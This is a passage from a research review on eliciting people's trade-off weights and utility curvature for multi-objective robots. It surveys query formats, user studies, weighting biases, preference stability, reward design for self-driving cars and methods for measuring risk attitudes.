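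In examples with two objectives, both formats soon led to a nearly optimal policy, but pairwise comparison left the utility of the other policies poorly known. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that this also slows the search for the best policy, because a system with a better overall estimate of utility can choose better questions.

The same simulations tested the linear prior mean and the virtual comparisons, the two ways of building in the assumption that more is better. Each improved on a model without this assumption, and the best results came from using the linear mean for the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

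### Job offers and traffic lights

Zintgraf and colleagues tested these formats with 50 crowd workers, who judged job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. Each worker had one minute per format, enough for about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three formats led to offers of similar utility, so ranking did not show the advantage it had in the simulations.

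The researchers wrote a utility function, described it to the workers in words as a persona, and scored the workers by that function. The study therefore measured how well people can apply a given utility function, not how well they know their own preferences. Answering for oneself would be harder for someone who has never decided how much salary a day at home is worth.

Most workers found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more complained about ranking. They felt best understood when comparing pairs, but more chose ranking as their favourite format for a decision tool, and clustering was the least popular.

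Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam did use their own judgement. They chose among 75 ways of controlling traffic in a busy area, with 11 objectives covering delays and queues for different directions and road users. They could stop whenever they were satisfied:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | pairwise | ranking |
| Pairwise | 22 questions in 4:06 minutes | 20 questions in 2:37 minutes |
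| Ranking | 8 questions in 1:43 minutes | 12 questions in 6:14 minutes |

Both experts preferred ranking. They reached the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's final choice depended on the format. The study can't show which format led to the better choice, because it had only two participants and no record of their true utility.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, in which 360 people each used one of six formats. Half adjusted the colours of photographs to their own taste, and the other half guided a language model that shortened news articles. Each person worked on three photographs or three articles, with up to 20 rounds per photograph or article.

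People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who compared results. Judging a list took longer per round than judging a pair, but no longer per item. People who had to rank without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who could declare a tie. Ties are useful for learning curvature. With equal weights, for example, an owner who is indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4) has a p of exactly 1/2, while a forced choice would show only whether p is above or below 1/2.

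Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking in which people can also place items closer together or further apart. They report the highest utility for this format, but they measured utility by the participants' own ratings or the system's estimates, with no independent check. Setting the distances also requires people to judge how much better one item is than another, and no choice can confirm those judgements.

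### Designing the comparison

Systems often pick questions from a stock of existing behaviours, which may not contain an informative pair. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new pairs instead. It draws several different weight vectors from its current distribution over the weights, computes the best behaviour for each, and finds the two behaviours whose comparison has the highest information gain. It also varies the simulated surroundings, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, and keeps the version that gives the most informative pair.

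The researchers tested the method with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task. They told participants to express the preference that a robot arm should avoid passing over electronics and that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads, even though crossing grass might use more energy. The main outcome was the correlation between rewards under the learned weights and rewards under weights the researchers had derived from these instructions.

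The new method's median correlation was 0.97 for the arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot. A method that showed random behaviours in random surroundings reached 0.75 and 0.57, and one that based its questions on the average of its current beliefs reached 0.51 and 0.38. All these differences were significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also found the new method's questions easier, rating them 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the alternatives.

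The study tested only linear weights, but considering a different environment could also help distinguish between guesses about curvature. In a building that allows the five policies above, p = 1 and p = −1 both lead to the steady policy, so the system has no useful pair to show. In a hypothetical building that allows only (9, 1) and (4, 4), p = 1 leads to the rushing policy, (9, 1), and p = −1 leads to the steady one, (4, 4).

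*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has already watched people demonstrate a task. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee, for example, may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from bystanders. The system keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about bystanders, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which directs them to the neglected objective. It can also tell the person which objective it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

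In the user study, 12 participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks in each of four conditions, which used the adjusted beliefs, the explanations, both or neither. Participants had been told to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study measured the true reward of the behaviours that the learned weights ranked highest. The adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved this reward significantly, and using both worked best. Explanations also lowered perceived workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the system did not have to work out which objective the demonstrations had neglected, because the researchers specified it.

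Explanations have a drawback when the system needs to learn trade-offs. In simulations with one neglected objective, they helped at first, but performance then declined as the system asked more questions. The system learned about the named objective from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly wasn't sure how much priority to give the named objective. This is a bigger problem for learning curvature, because an owner who looks only at care reveals nothing about how much speed they would give up for it. The study again tested only linear weights.

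### Preferences in words

People can also describe what they want, and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) combines descriptions with choices. A language model first finds about ten qualities that matter in a domain, such as the emotional depth of a film. After each choice, the system shows the person in plain language what it has inferred about their tastes, and the person can correct it. For example, a viewer who chose a sad film for its director can remove the inference that they love sad films.

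In preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, all according to their own preferences. Restricting the model to the named qualities improved its predictions of choices not used to fit it, and people's corrections improved them further. The underlying utility was linear, so the corrections could change a quality's weight but could not make its value depend on the other qualities.

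In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), people's concrete requests were more informative than their abstract priorities about their preferences for measurable features. The study analysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot responses by 1,396 people, who had first said how important seven qualities were to them. People who prioritised a quality did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures of it, though they did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. When people had asked for brevity in written feedback, even after a previous conversation, length raised their ratings less. A robot's owner may therefore reveal more by saying "go round the rug" than that care is important.

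*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) turns such requests directly into weights. One language model rewrites the request as a rule for a particular setting, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen. Another converts the rules that apply into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. A robot trained on many weighted sums can change its behaviour to match these weights without retraining.

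In the user study, 24 participants described how they would want a robot to move through four indoor scenes. They rated the resulting rules and explanations, and gave the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for its rules. The robot did not act on the weights during the study, so the ratings don't show whether participants would have liked its behaviour. In a separate test on 27 scenes, the weights from the best of four language models differed from the researchers' handmade weights by 0.10 on average. These were older models, so current ones may do better.

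Tests on a real robot in a home showed that a correctly understood request can have side effects. When the researchers asked the robot to keep farther from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. When they asked for an efficient route, its path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second.

An owner could easily describe curvature in words, for example "hurry, but only once nothing is breaking". This system's rules can change the weights from room to room, but four fixed weights cannot represent a preference that depends on how well the robot is already doing.

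### Limits and targets

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to modelling that kind of preference. Users set a target and a strict limit for each objective. A doctor planning radiotherapy may aim to cover 95% of a tumour and refuse to go below 90%. The system shows a few options, the user moves one target or limit, and the system infers which options they now prefer. The utility function changes slope at these levels, so the exchange rate between objectives depends on how much of each the plan already achieves.

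In a study, 21 crowd workers chose magazine covers that balanced realism and vivid colour to suit an assigned goal. After two rounds, participants found better options with the new format than with pairwise comparison or full ranking. They also did better with it than with partial ranking, but that difference was not significant. They rated the new format the most expressive, at 4.25 out of 5, but also the most demanding.

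A radiotherapy expert then used the system to plan treatments from three past patients' data, with six objectives and half an hour per case. The plans scored 11% above the clinically approved ones on average, while plans made with the other formats scored 18 to 20% below. But this score was a plain average over the six objectives, so it could hide a serious shortfall on one of them.

The studies with people differ in whose preferences they tested and in the utility functions they could represent:

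| Study | People | Preference | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues, job offers | 50 | assigned | flexible, can be curved |
| Zintgraf and colleagues, traffic | 2 | their own | flexible, can be curved |
| Chen, Truong and colleagues, covers | 21 | assigned | curved by targets and limits |
| Tung and colleagues | 25 | assigned | linear |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | assigned | linear |
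| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 899 | their own | linear |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | 24 | their own | linear |

Ou and colleagues also used flexible models, but theirs related people's answers to settings such as brightness rather than to scores on separate objectives. None of the studies tested curvature itself. Those with curved functions measured how good the chosen option was or what people thought of the format, and a system can find a good option even when its estimate of p is badly wrong.

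## How reliably people express trade-off weights

A system that fits weights to an owner's answers assumes that the owner has stable weights and that the answers express them. Decision analysts have tested these assumptions since the 1970s, usually by asking people for the same weights in more than one way. The answers depend on many things besides the person's preferences, including details an engineer may settle without much thought, such as whether to treat "care" as one objective or two.

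### Importance and range

The most direct way to learn people's weights is to ask how important each objective is. But when each objective is scaled from its worst available level to its best, an objective should get less weight if the difference between those levels is smaller. For example, carefulness should get little weight if all the available robots are about equally careful.

People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) reviews such studies with an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights as theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. Fischer's direct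 ratings scored 0.12. Von Nitzsch and Weber devised the index for *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) and found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

Monat gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, and is choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches every attribute to a 0-to-10 scale, the cheapest car gets 7 points, all for its price. The most expensive car, which is the best on everything else, gets 3. The weights alone produce this extreme trade-off, in which the buyer saves $200 but gives up large gains on three objectives.

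When the weights are fully adjusted for the range, price gets a weight of only 0.18, and the most expensive car outscores the cheapest by 8.2 to 1.8. With an adjustment that scores 0.62 on the index, price still has a weight of 0.51, and the cheapest car still comes out ahead, by 5.1 to 4.9.

One explanation is that people take "how important is price?" as a question about price in general and assume a range of prices from their own experience. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this explanation. In five, participants' weights did not change with the range presented. The weights did change in the sixth, which used invented scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

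Monat suggests letting people set the ends of each objective's scale, from the worst to the best outcome they can imagine, and keeping those ends fixed when the list of options changes. This suits a robot that will meet new options, because its stored weights will still mean the same thing. But the method relies on the robot's owner having that same range in mind when judging how important each objective is.

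### Swing weighting

The more common remedy is swing weighting, which builds the range into the question. Suppose an owner is choosing among robots that differ in three ways. The analyst first writes down the worst and best available level of each objective and asks the owner to imagine a robot that is worst on everything. The owner may move one objective to its best level and picks care, which gets 100 points. The owner then judges how much the other two improvements, or swings, are worth by comparison. Dividing the points by their total, 200, gives the weights:

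| Objective | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles broken per thousand | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Deliveries per hour | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Noise in decibels | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0.2 |

The analyst can check the answers against each other. The points for speed and noise add up to 100, the same as for care, so the owner should be indifferent between improving care alone and improving the other two together. If value rises evenly along each scale, the weights also imply that one fewer broken bottle per thousand is worth 1.7 deliveries per hour, which the owner may accept or reject.

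In Fischer's experiments, swing weights scored 0.62 on the range index, far better than direct ratings but short of 1. Suppose the worst robot leaves the market, so breakages now range only from 10 to 0. The weight on care should then drop from 100 points to 50. An owner who adjusts only halfway gives it 75, which makes a broken bottle appear to be worth 2.5 deliveries per hour, although the owner's preferences have not changed.

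Swing weighting is also biased, because the owner starts from the most important objective and may not score the others far enough below its 100 points. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which swing weights were too low for the more important attributes and too high for the less important ones. The same happened with a method that starts from the least important attribute, so reversing the order doesn't remove the bias.

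Swing weighting can also fail when the utility function is curved. Suppose the worst level of each objective is 0 and the owner's utility is the geometric mean. A robot that is worst on everything then has a utility of 0, and so does a robot that is perfect on care and worst on the rest. No single swing changes the owner's utility, so the points don't measure the weights. The same is true of every power mean with a p of 0 or less. Starting the imagined robot from an acceptable level on every objective would avoid this, but the points would then depend on which level the analyst chose.

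### One objective or two

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives that were described by three, four, five or six attributes in all. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though less when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

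*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models the splitting bias as people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little. Suppose an owner's true weight on speed is 0.7, and the owner moves only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With speed and care as the only objectives, the owner starts at 0.5 and states a weight of 0.6 on speed. If the engineer splits care into breakages and spills, the owner starts at one third and states 0.52. The split alone raises the total stated weight on care from 0.4 to 0.48.

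Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over large groups don't describe individuals. Group averages tend towards equal weights, so they can show a pattern that few members of the group share. The size of the bias for a single owner is therefore uncertain. An engineer can still test for it easily by asking the owner for the weights twice, first with care as a single objective and then with it divided into parts.

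### Choosing and matching

People can express trade-off weights by choosing between options, as in comparison queries, or by matching, where they fill in the number that makes two options equally good. Matching looks more efficient because a single answer gives an exchange rate. The two methods often give different results, although they should agree.

Suppose a skier says that a trip with a 90% chance of good snow would have to cost $450 to be as good as a $300 trip with a 50% chance, but then chooses the first trip over the second when it costs $500. The two answers imply different exchange rates between money and the chance of good snow. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, attribute such reversals to weights that change with the task, because the most prominent attribute counts for more when people choose between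 options than when they match them, as the skier did by naming a price. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because choosing requires people to tell options apart, while matching requires them to make options equal.

Matching also distorts weights through the form of the response, whose effect on trade-offs Delquié's *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993) examined. According to the later *Bi-Matching*, people give extra weight to the attribute in which they answer. The distortion can be very large. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods. Huber, Ariely and Fischer's *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (2002) reports that when people priced each attribute in money, the implied importance of money was ten times as great as under the other three methods.

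These comparisons show that at least one method is wrong, but not which one. Huber and colleagues found a way to identify it by telling people which preferences to express. Eighty business students acted for a company that sells ski trips, and bars on the screen showed the company's values throughout. One attribute, either price or another, had 36% of the total weight, and four others shared the rest. After training, each student rated 18 trips, chose from 18 sets of three and matched 18 pairs, with a bonus for accuracy.

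In matching, the students overweighted the response attribute by 46%, which raises its weight from 36% to about 53%. In a second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, the error was 23%. In choices and ratings, the students gave the top attribute slightly too little weight, whereas Tversky and colleagues' work would predict too much. Huber and colleagues suspect that displaying all the values encouraged the students to treat attributes more equally.

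Choices had a different flaw, which matters more for learning curvature. In the first study, the company valued the step from an attribute's worst level to its middle level exactly as much as the step from the middle to the best. In their choices, the students gave the lower step 39% too much weight, or about 70% of the total instead of half. If the worst level is 0, an analyst who fits a power function to those values gets an exponent of about 0.5, which implies strong curvature even though the students were applying linear values. Matching showed no significant error of this kind, so neither format is reliable for both weights and curvature.

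Another way to reduce the error is to combine questions that bias the answers in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues studied a trade-off procedure in which the analyst compares every attribute with one reference attribute. They had 336 people judge apartments, using the most important attribute as the reference, then the least important, then both. The choice of reference significantly changed the weights, and using both reduced the bias. A system that learns from matching could likewise ask for half the answers in units of speed and half in units of care.

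### Refusing to trade

Some people won't state an exchange rate at all. Baron and Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), describe values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. They suggest that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. For example, an owner might hold that a robot must never push past a child, whatever the benefit.

No weight in a weighted sum can represent a refusal to trade one objective for another at any rate. Suppose the most generous offer in the questions is 20 points of speed for one point of care, and the owner refuses every time. The answers imply only that care has more than 20 times the weight of speed, or over 0.952 of the total. Under the logistic model, the fit keeps improving as the weight on care approaches one, so the estimate depends on the largest offer tested and on the prior or the stopping rule.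 If the estimate is 0.96, the robot will give up a point of care for anything above 24 points of speed, even though the owner would refuse that trade.

An owner's refusal to trade away something they hold sacred is better represented as a constraint on what the robot may do than by adding curvature to the utility function. At the extreme of curvature, utility is the minimum of the scores, so the robot prioritizes whichever score is lowest, even if the owner holds a different one sacred. Scores for outcomes also don't distinguish between the robot pushing a child and the child tripping.

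However, some refusals are less absolute than they sound. People are less likely to claim a protected value when the violation is small or improbable. Earlier research had found that people with protected values pay less attention to quantities, such as how much harm a choice prevents. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested this with two ways of asking and reproduced the finding with one of them. Before building in a constraint, an engineer should ask whether the owner would accept a very small violation in exchange for a very large benefit. Some owners will accept if the benefit is large enough, and others will refuse however large it is.

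### The same question over two weeks

Most elicitation systems question people in a single session. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and body weight. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session with the patients and features reordered.

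Stability is the share of times a participant gave their own more common answer, so it can't fall below 50%. Among the 52 participants who answered at least half the questions, stability was 99% or higher on three easy pairs of patients and 86 to 88% on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. People took longer over the unstable answers, so these were not careless. Unstable answers were more common when the participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

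This pattern roughly matches the logistic model's assumption that people err more on close calls. It is harder to tell whether the weights themselves drift. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on 89%.

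The study by Boerstler and colleagues shows that close moral judgements are unstable, but not that people's weights change from day to day. They take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the simulated participants never made mistakes, so a person with fixed weights and some random error would also fall below 89%. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions appears even in the simulation, where it comes from fitting a model to so few answers. The comparison with other people is also too harsh, because each of those models was fitted to all of a person's sessions and was more precise.

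The finding still complicates active questioning, because the close calls that teach a system the most about the weights also get the least repeatable answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit of active questioning depends on the assumptions made about a person's preferences and on how much their answers vary. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. Even a few repeats would let a system estimate how much a person's answers vary instead of assuming it.

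Their participants were mostly American and had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently, or less. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgement in trolley-type dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

### Exchange rates in driving rewards

Specialists can set the weights directly instead of answering questionnaires, but they may not realize what their numbers imply. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and calculated how many collisions each would allow.

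They compared three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. A reward function gives each a total, $G$. At some probability of success $p$ (here not the exponent of a power mean), the function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\, G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\, G(\text{crash}).$$

At that point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash. If a full trip has length $d$, the car drives

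$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) d$$

kilometres per collision. Any car that crashes less often than this should drive, by the standard of the reward function.

For example, suppose a trip is 10 kilometres long, each kilometre earns 1 point and a crash loses 20. A successful trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 0.6, which means 1.5 successful trips per crash, or 20 kilometres per crash. If the penalty is only 4, a crash halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1, so even a guaranteed crash scores higher than staying parked.

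Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate had this preference. They also estimated how often legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash, and none of the nine reward functions required a car to crash less often than that. Under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety isn't the right standard.

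These researchers would very probably reject such exchange rates if asked about them directly. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had started from a weighted sum and adjusted it until the trained car behaved acceptably, so their weights reflect what made training work rather than how bad they consider a collision. One defense of light penalties is that a heavy one may teach a car early in training never to move, but Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still pay too little attention to designing rewards for driving.

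The calculation also helps with weights learned from comparisons. An owner who can't say whether 0.96 is the right weight on care may know immediately whether one point of care is worth 24 points of speed.

### Preferences made by the question

Many psychologists would not call all of this error, because they think people often have no exchange rate in mind until asked, and then construct one from whatever the question makes salient. On this view, choosing and matching produce two different preferences rather than distorted versions of a single underlying one. If so, there may be no true weight vector for a learning algorithm to converge to, and collecting more answers in one format will only give a more precise estimate of the preference that format produces.

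People plausibly construct their preferences when a trade-off is unfamiliar, such as decibels against broken bottles. Their preferences also seem to settle as they gain experience with a trade-off, as one would expect if they were constructing them. But construction can't explain everything. The students in Huber and colleagues' study had the correct values in front of them and still overweighted the response attribute by 46%. The car buyer who ends up with the worst car to save $200 would probably call that a mistake. Construction also has limits, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never wavered on the easy pairs.

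A system can therefore treat the answers from different formats as defining a range of acceptable weights, and ask the owner to settle only the disagreements that would change the robot's behaviour. How much the range matters depends on the available policies. Suppose an owner's weight on speed is 0.45 and matching inflates it by 46%, to 0.66. Among the five policies from crawling to racing, a weighted sum selects the brisk policy, (9, 4), instead of the steady one, (7, 7), which is a moderate error. If the only policies are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), the same inflation switches the robot from one extreme, (1, 9), to the other, (9, 1).

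Curvature can offset some of the error in a measured weight. With p = −1, the robot chooses (4, 4) at both weights. With p = 0, it chooses (4, 4) at 0.45 but (9, 1) at 0.66, so even with substantial curvature, a badly measured weight can lead the robot back to the lopsided option.

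## How reliably people express curvature

Curvature appears only in how exchange rates change from one outcome to another, so estimating it takes more answers than estimating weights, and errors in those answers distort the estimate more.

The two attitudes to measure are dislike of risk, which matters under ESR, and dislike of imbalance. Most experiments use gambles, usually for money.

### Four ways to measure an attitude to risk

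Suppose a robot is as likely to bring 100 intact bottles as none. In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst asks the robot's owner which guaranteed number of bottles would be just as good. If the owner says 25, then 25 bottles have half the utility of 100. If the analyst assumes a power function, $u(x) = x^a$, solving $(25/100)^a = 1/2$ gives an exponent of 0.5, which makes utility the square root of the number of bottles. An exponent of 1 means no curvature, and lower exponents mean more curvature.

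In the probability-equivalent method, people are given a guaranteed number and state the lowest chance of success at which they would take the gamble instead. The same owner would swap a guaranteed 50 bottles for a gamble on 100 only if the chance of success were at least 71%, because the square root of 50 is 71% of the square root of 100.

A price list replaces the open question with a series of choices between the same gamble and a guaranteed amount that rises from row to row. If the owner prefers the gamble to 24 bottles but prefers 26 bottles to the gamble, the analyst estimates the certainty equivalent at 25 bottles.

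All three methods assume that the owner treats a 50% chance as 50%. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a formula that drops this assumption. For a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $q$ and a smaller amount $z$ otherwise, the predicted certainty equivalent is

$$\widehat{ce} = v^{-1}\big[\,w(q)\,v(x) + (1 - w(q))\,v(z)\,\big],$$

where $v$ is the person's value function and $w(q)$ is the weight they give to the probability $q$. A certainty equivalent therefore reflects both functions, as *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) points out, and cannot separate them by itself. Suppose an owner values every bottle equally but gives a 50% chance of success a weight of only 0.4. This owner's certainty equivalent is 40 bottles. An analyst who takes the 50% at face value gets an exponent of 0.76, although the owner's value function has no curvature at all.

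The trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed in 1996, avoids this problem by comparing gambles with gambles. Suppose two robots' results depend on the same coin toss. The analyst asks which number of bottles X would make them equally good, and uses each answer in the next question:

| Question | First robot (heads, tails) | Second robot (heads, tails) | Owner's answer |
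|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36, 25 | X, 16 | 49 |
| 2 | 49, 25 | X, 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64, 25 | X, 16 | 81 |

In every question, the second robot brings 9 fewer bottles on tails, and the extra bottles on heads have to make up for this. If heads has probability $q$, the first two answers mean that

$$q\,[u(49) - u(36)] = (1-q)\,[u(25) - u(16)] = q\,[u(64) - u(49)].$$

The probability cancels, so going from 36 bottles to 49 is worth as much as going from 49 to 64, or from 64 to 81. These equally valued steps grow from 13 bottles to 15 to 17, so each further bottle is worth less. The steps fit a square-root utility, which rises by exactly 1 at each step.

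If the owner gives heads a weight of 0.4 and tails 0.6, the same terms cancel. The answers become 56.25, 81 and 110.25, and their square roots still rise by equal amounts, now 1.5. The analyst recovers the right function without knowing the weight, or even the probability, as long as the owner gives heads the same weight in every question.

The method needs more questions than the others, and its gambles are harder to picture. An error in one answer also carries over into later questions.

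### Different methods, different curves

Wakker and Deneffe tried three of these methods on the same people. In one experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. In the other, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. Wakker and Deneffe excluded people whose answers were incomplete or inconsistent, or who had no point of indifference, which left 41 people in the medical experiment and 36 in the investment experiment.

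On average, 17 years of life was halfway in value between 6 and 31.5 years when measured by the trade-off method. The average certainty equivalent of an even chance of 6 or 31.5 years was lower, at 15.2 years. The 20 people who also answered probability questions wanted a 70% chance of the longer life before they would give up the halfway value for the gamble, whereas consistent answers would have been 50%.

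These averages imply quite different exponents, here with the lowest outcome as the zero point:

| Method | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Probability equivalent | 0.43 | 0.77 |

People were significantly more risk averse about years of life than about money under the two older methods, but the difference was small and not significant under the trade-off method. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people's utility curves for money and years of life were similar, and that the extra caution about life came from how people treated the probabilities.

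The stakes were hypothetical. Everybody also answered the trade-off questions first and the probability questions last, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. But Wakker and Deneffe cite earlier findings, including Hershey and Schoemaker's from 1985, that the standard methods disagree systematically and that probability equivalents imply very high risk aversion.

### Agreement between tasks and over time

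Different methods of measuring curvature mostly disagree even about who is more cautious than whom, which researchers call the risk elicitation puzzle. In one study, 1,507 adults did six tasks for real money, including lottery choices and a game of pumping up a balloon that may burst. Nobody was classified as risk seeking on one task, but 79% were on another. Only 13% of people fell on the same side of neutral in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the participants at random. The correlations between people's ranks on different tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

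Allowing for probability weighting didn't resolve the disagreement between tasks. In the three tasks that suited such a model, the median exponents of the value function were 0.10, 0.62 and 0.86, and the estimates for individuals hardly correlated across tasks. Neither poor numeracy nor measurement error explained much of the disagreement.

The results look more reliable when people describe themselves. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures, also in 1,507 adults, and found a general factor of risk preference that was highly stable over time. This factor came from people's statements about their willingness to take risks, and it also appeared in reports of how often they did risky things. However, people's statements about their willingness correlated only weakly with their behaviour in the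 tasks.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, confirms this split. It combined long-running surveys covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.61 for statements about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour, and 0.25 for tasks such as lottery choices.

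The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two self-descriptions, 0.20 between two tasks, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, even though unreliable measures can't correlate strongly. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different things.

"Are you generally willing to take risks?" gets a fairly stable answer, but a system can't calculate an exponent from it. For that, the system needs to know how many bottles the person considers as good as a gamble on 100. Lottery choices show this, but much less reliably. Suppose the average exponent in the population is 0.8 and an owner's lottery choices imply 0.4. With a reliability of 0.25 and normally distributed errors, the best estimate for this owner is 0.7, much closer to the population average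 than to 0.4.

Bagaïni and colleagues found measures with several items considerably more reliable than those with one, and *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and remarkable stability for two choice tasks. Estimates from those tasks correlated well with people's financial decisions but were largely uncorrelated with their decisions in other areas. An exponent estimated from questions about money may therefore be a poor guide to the curvature of a person's utility for bottles.

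### Lotteries without the risk

People typically pay more than a gamble's average payout when the chance of winning is small, and less when it is large. The pattern reverses for losses. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles, explains it by probability weighting and also includes loss aversion.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns also appear without risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In its "mirror", they would receive the average of all the boxes, here $22.50. A mirror contains no risk, so pricing it at anything other than the average is a mistake.

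In the main experiment, 184 participants used price lists to value 12 lotteries and their mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in the lotteries also tended to show them strongly in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value. Among students with five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

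This comparison matters for the choice between SER and ESR. A lottery gives the result of a single run, while its mirror gives the average of many. If owners value the two equally, they may not be distinguishing a robot's average performance from its performance on one day, and their answers won't reveal which criterion they want.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argue that the participants were confused. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 75% of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In the full sample, 21% put a higher price on a worse option, such as by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier experiments, about 3% did so.

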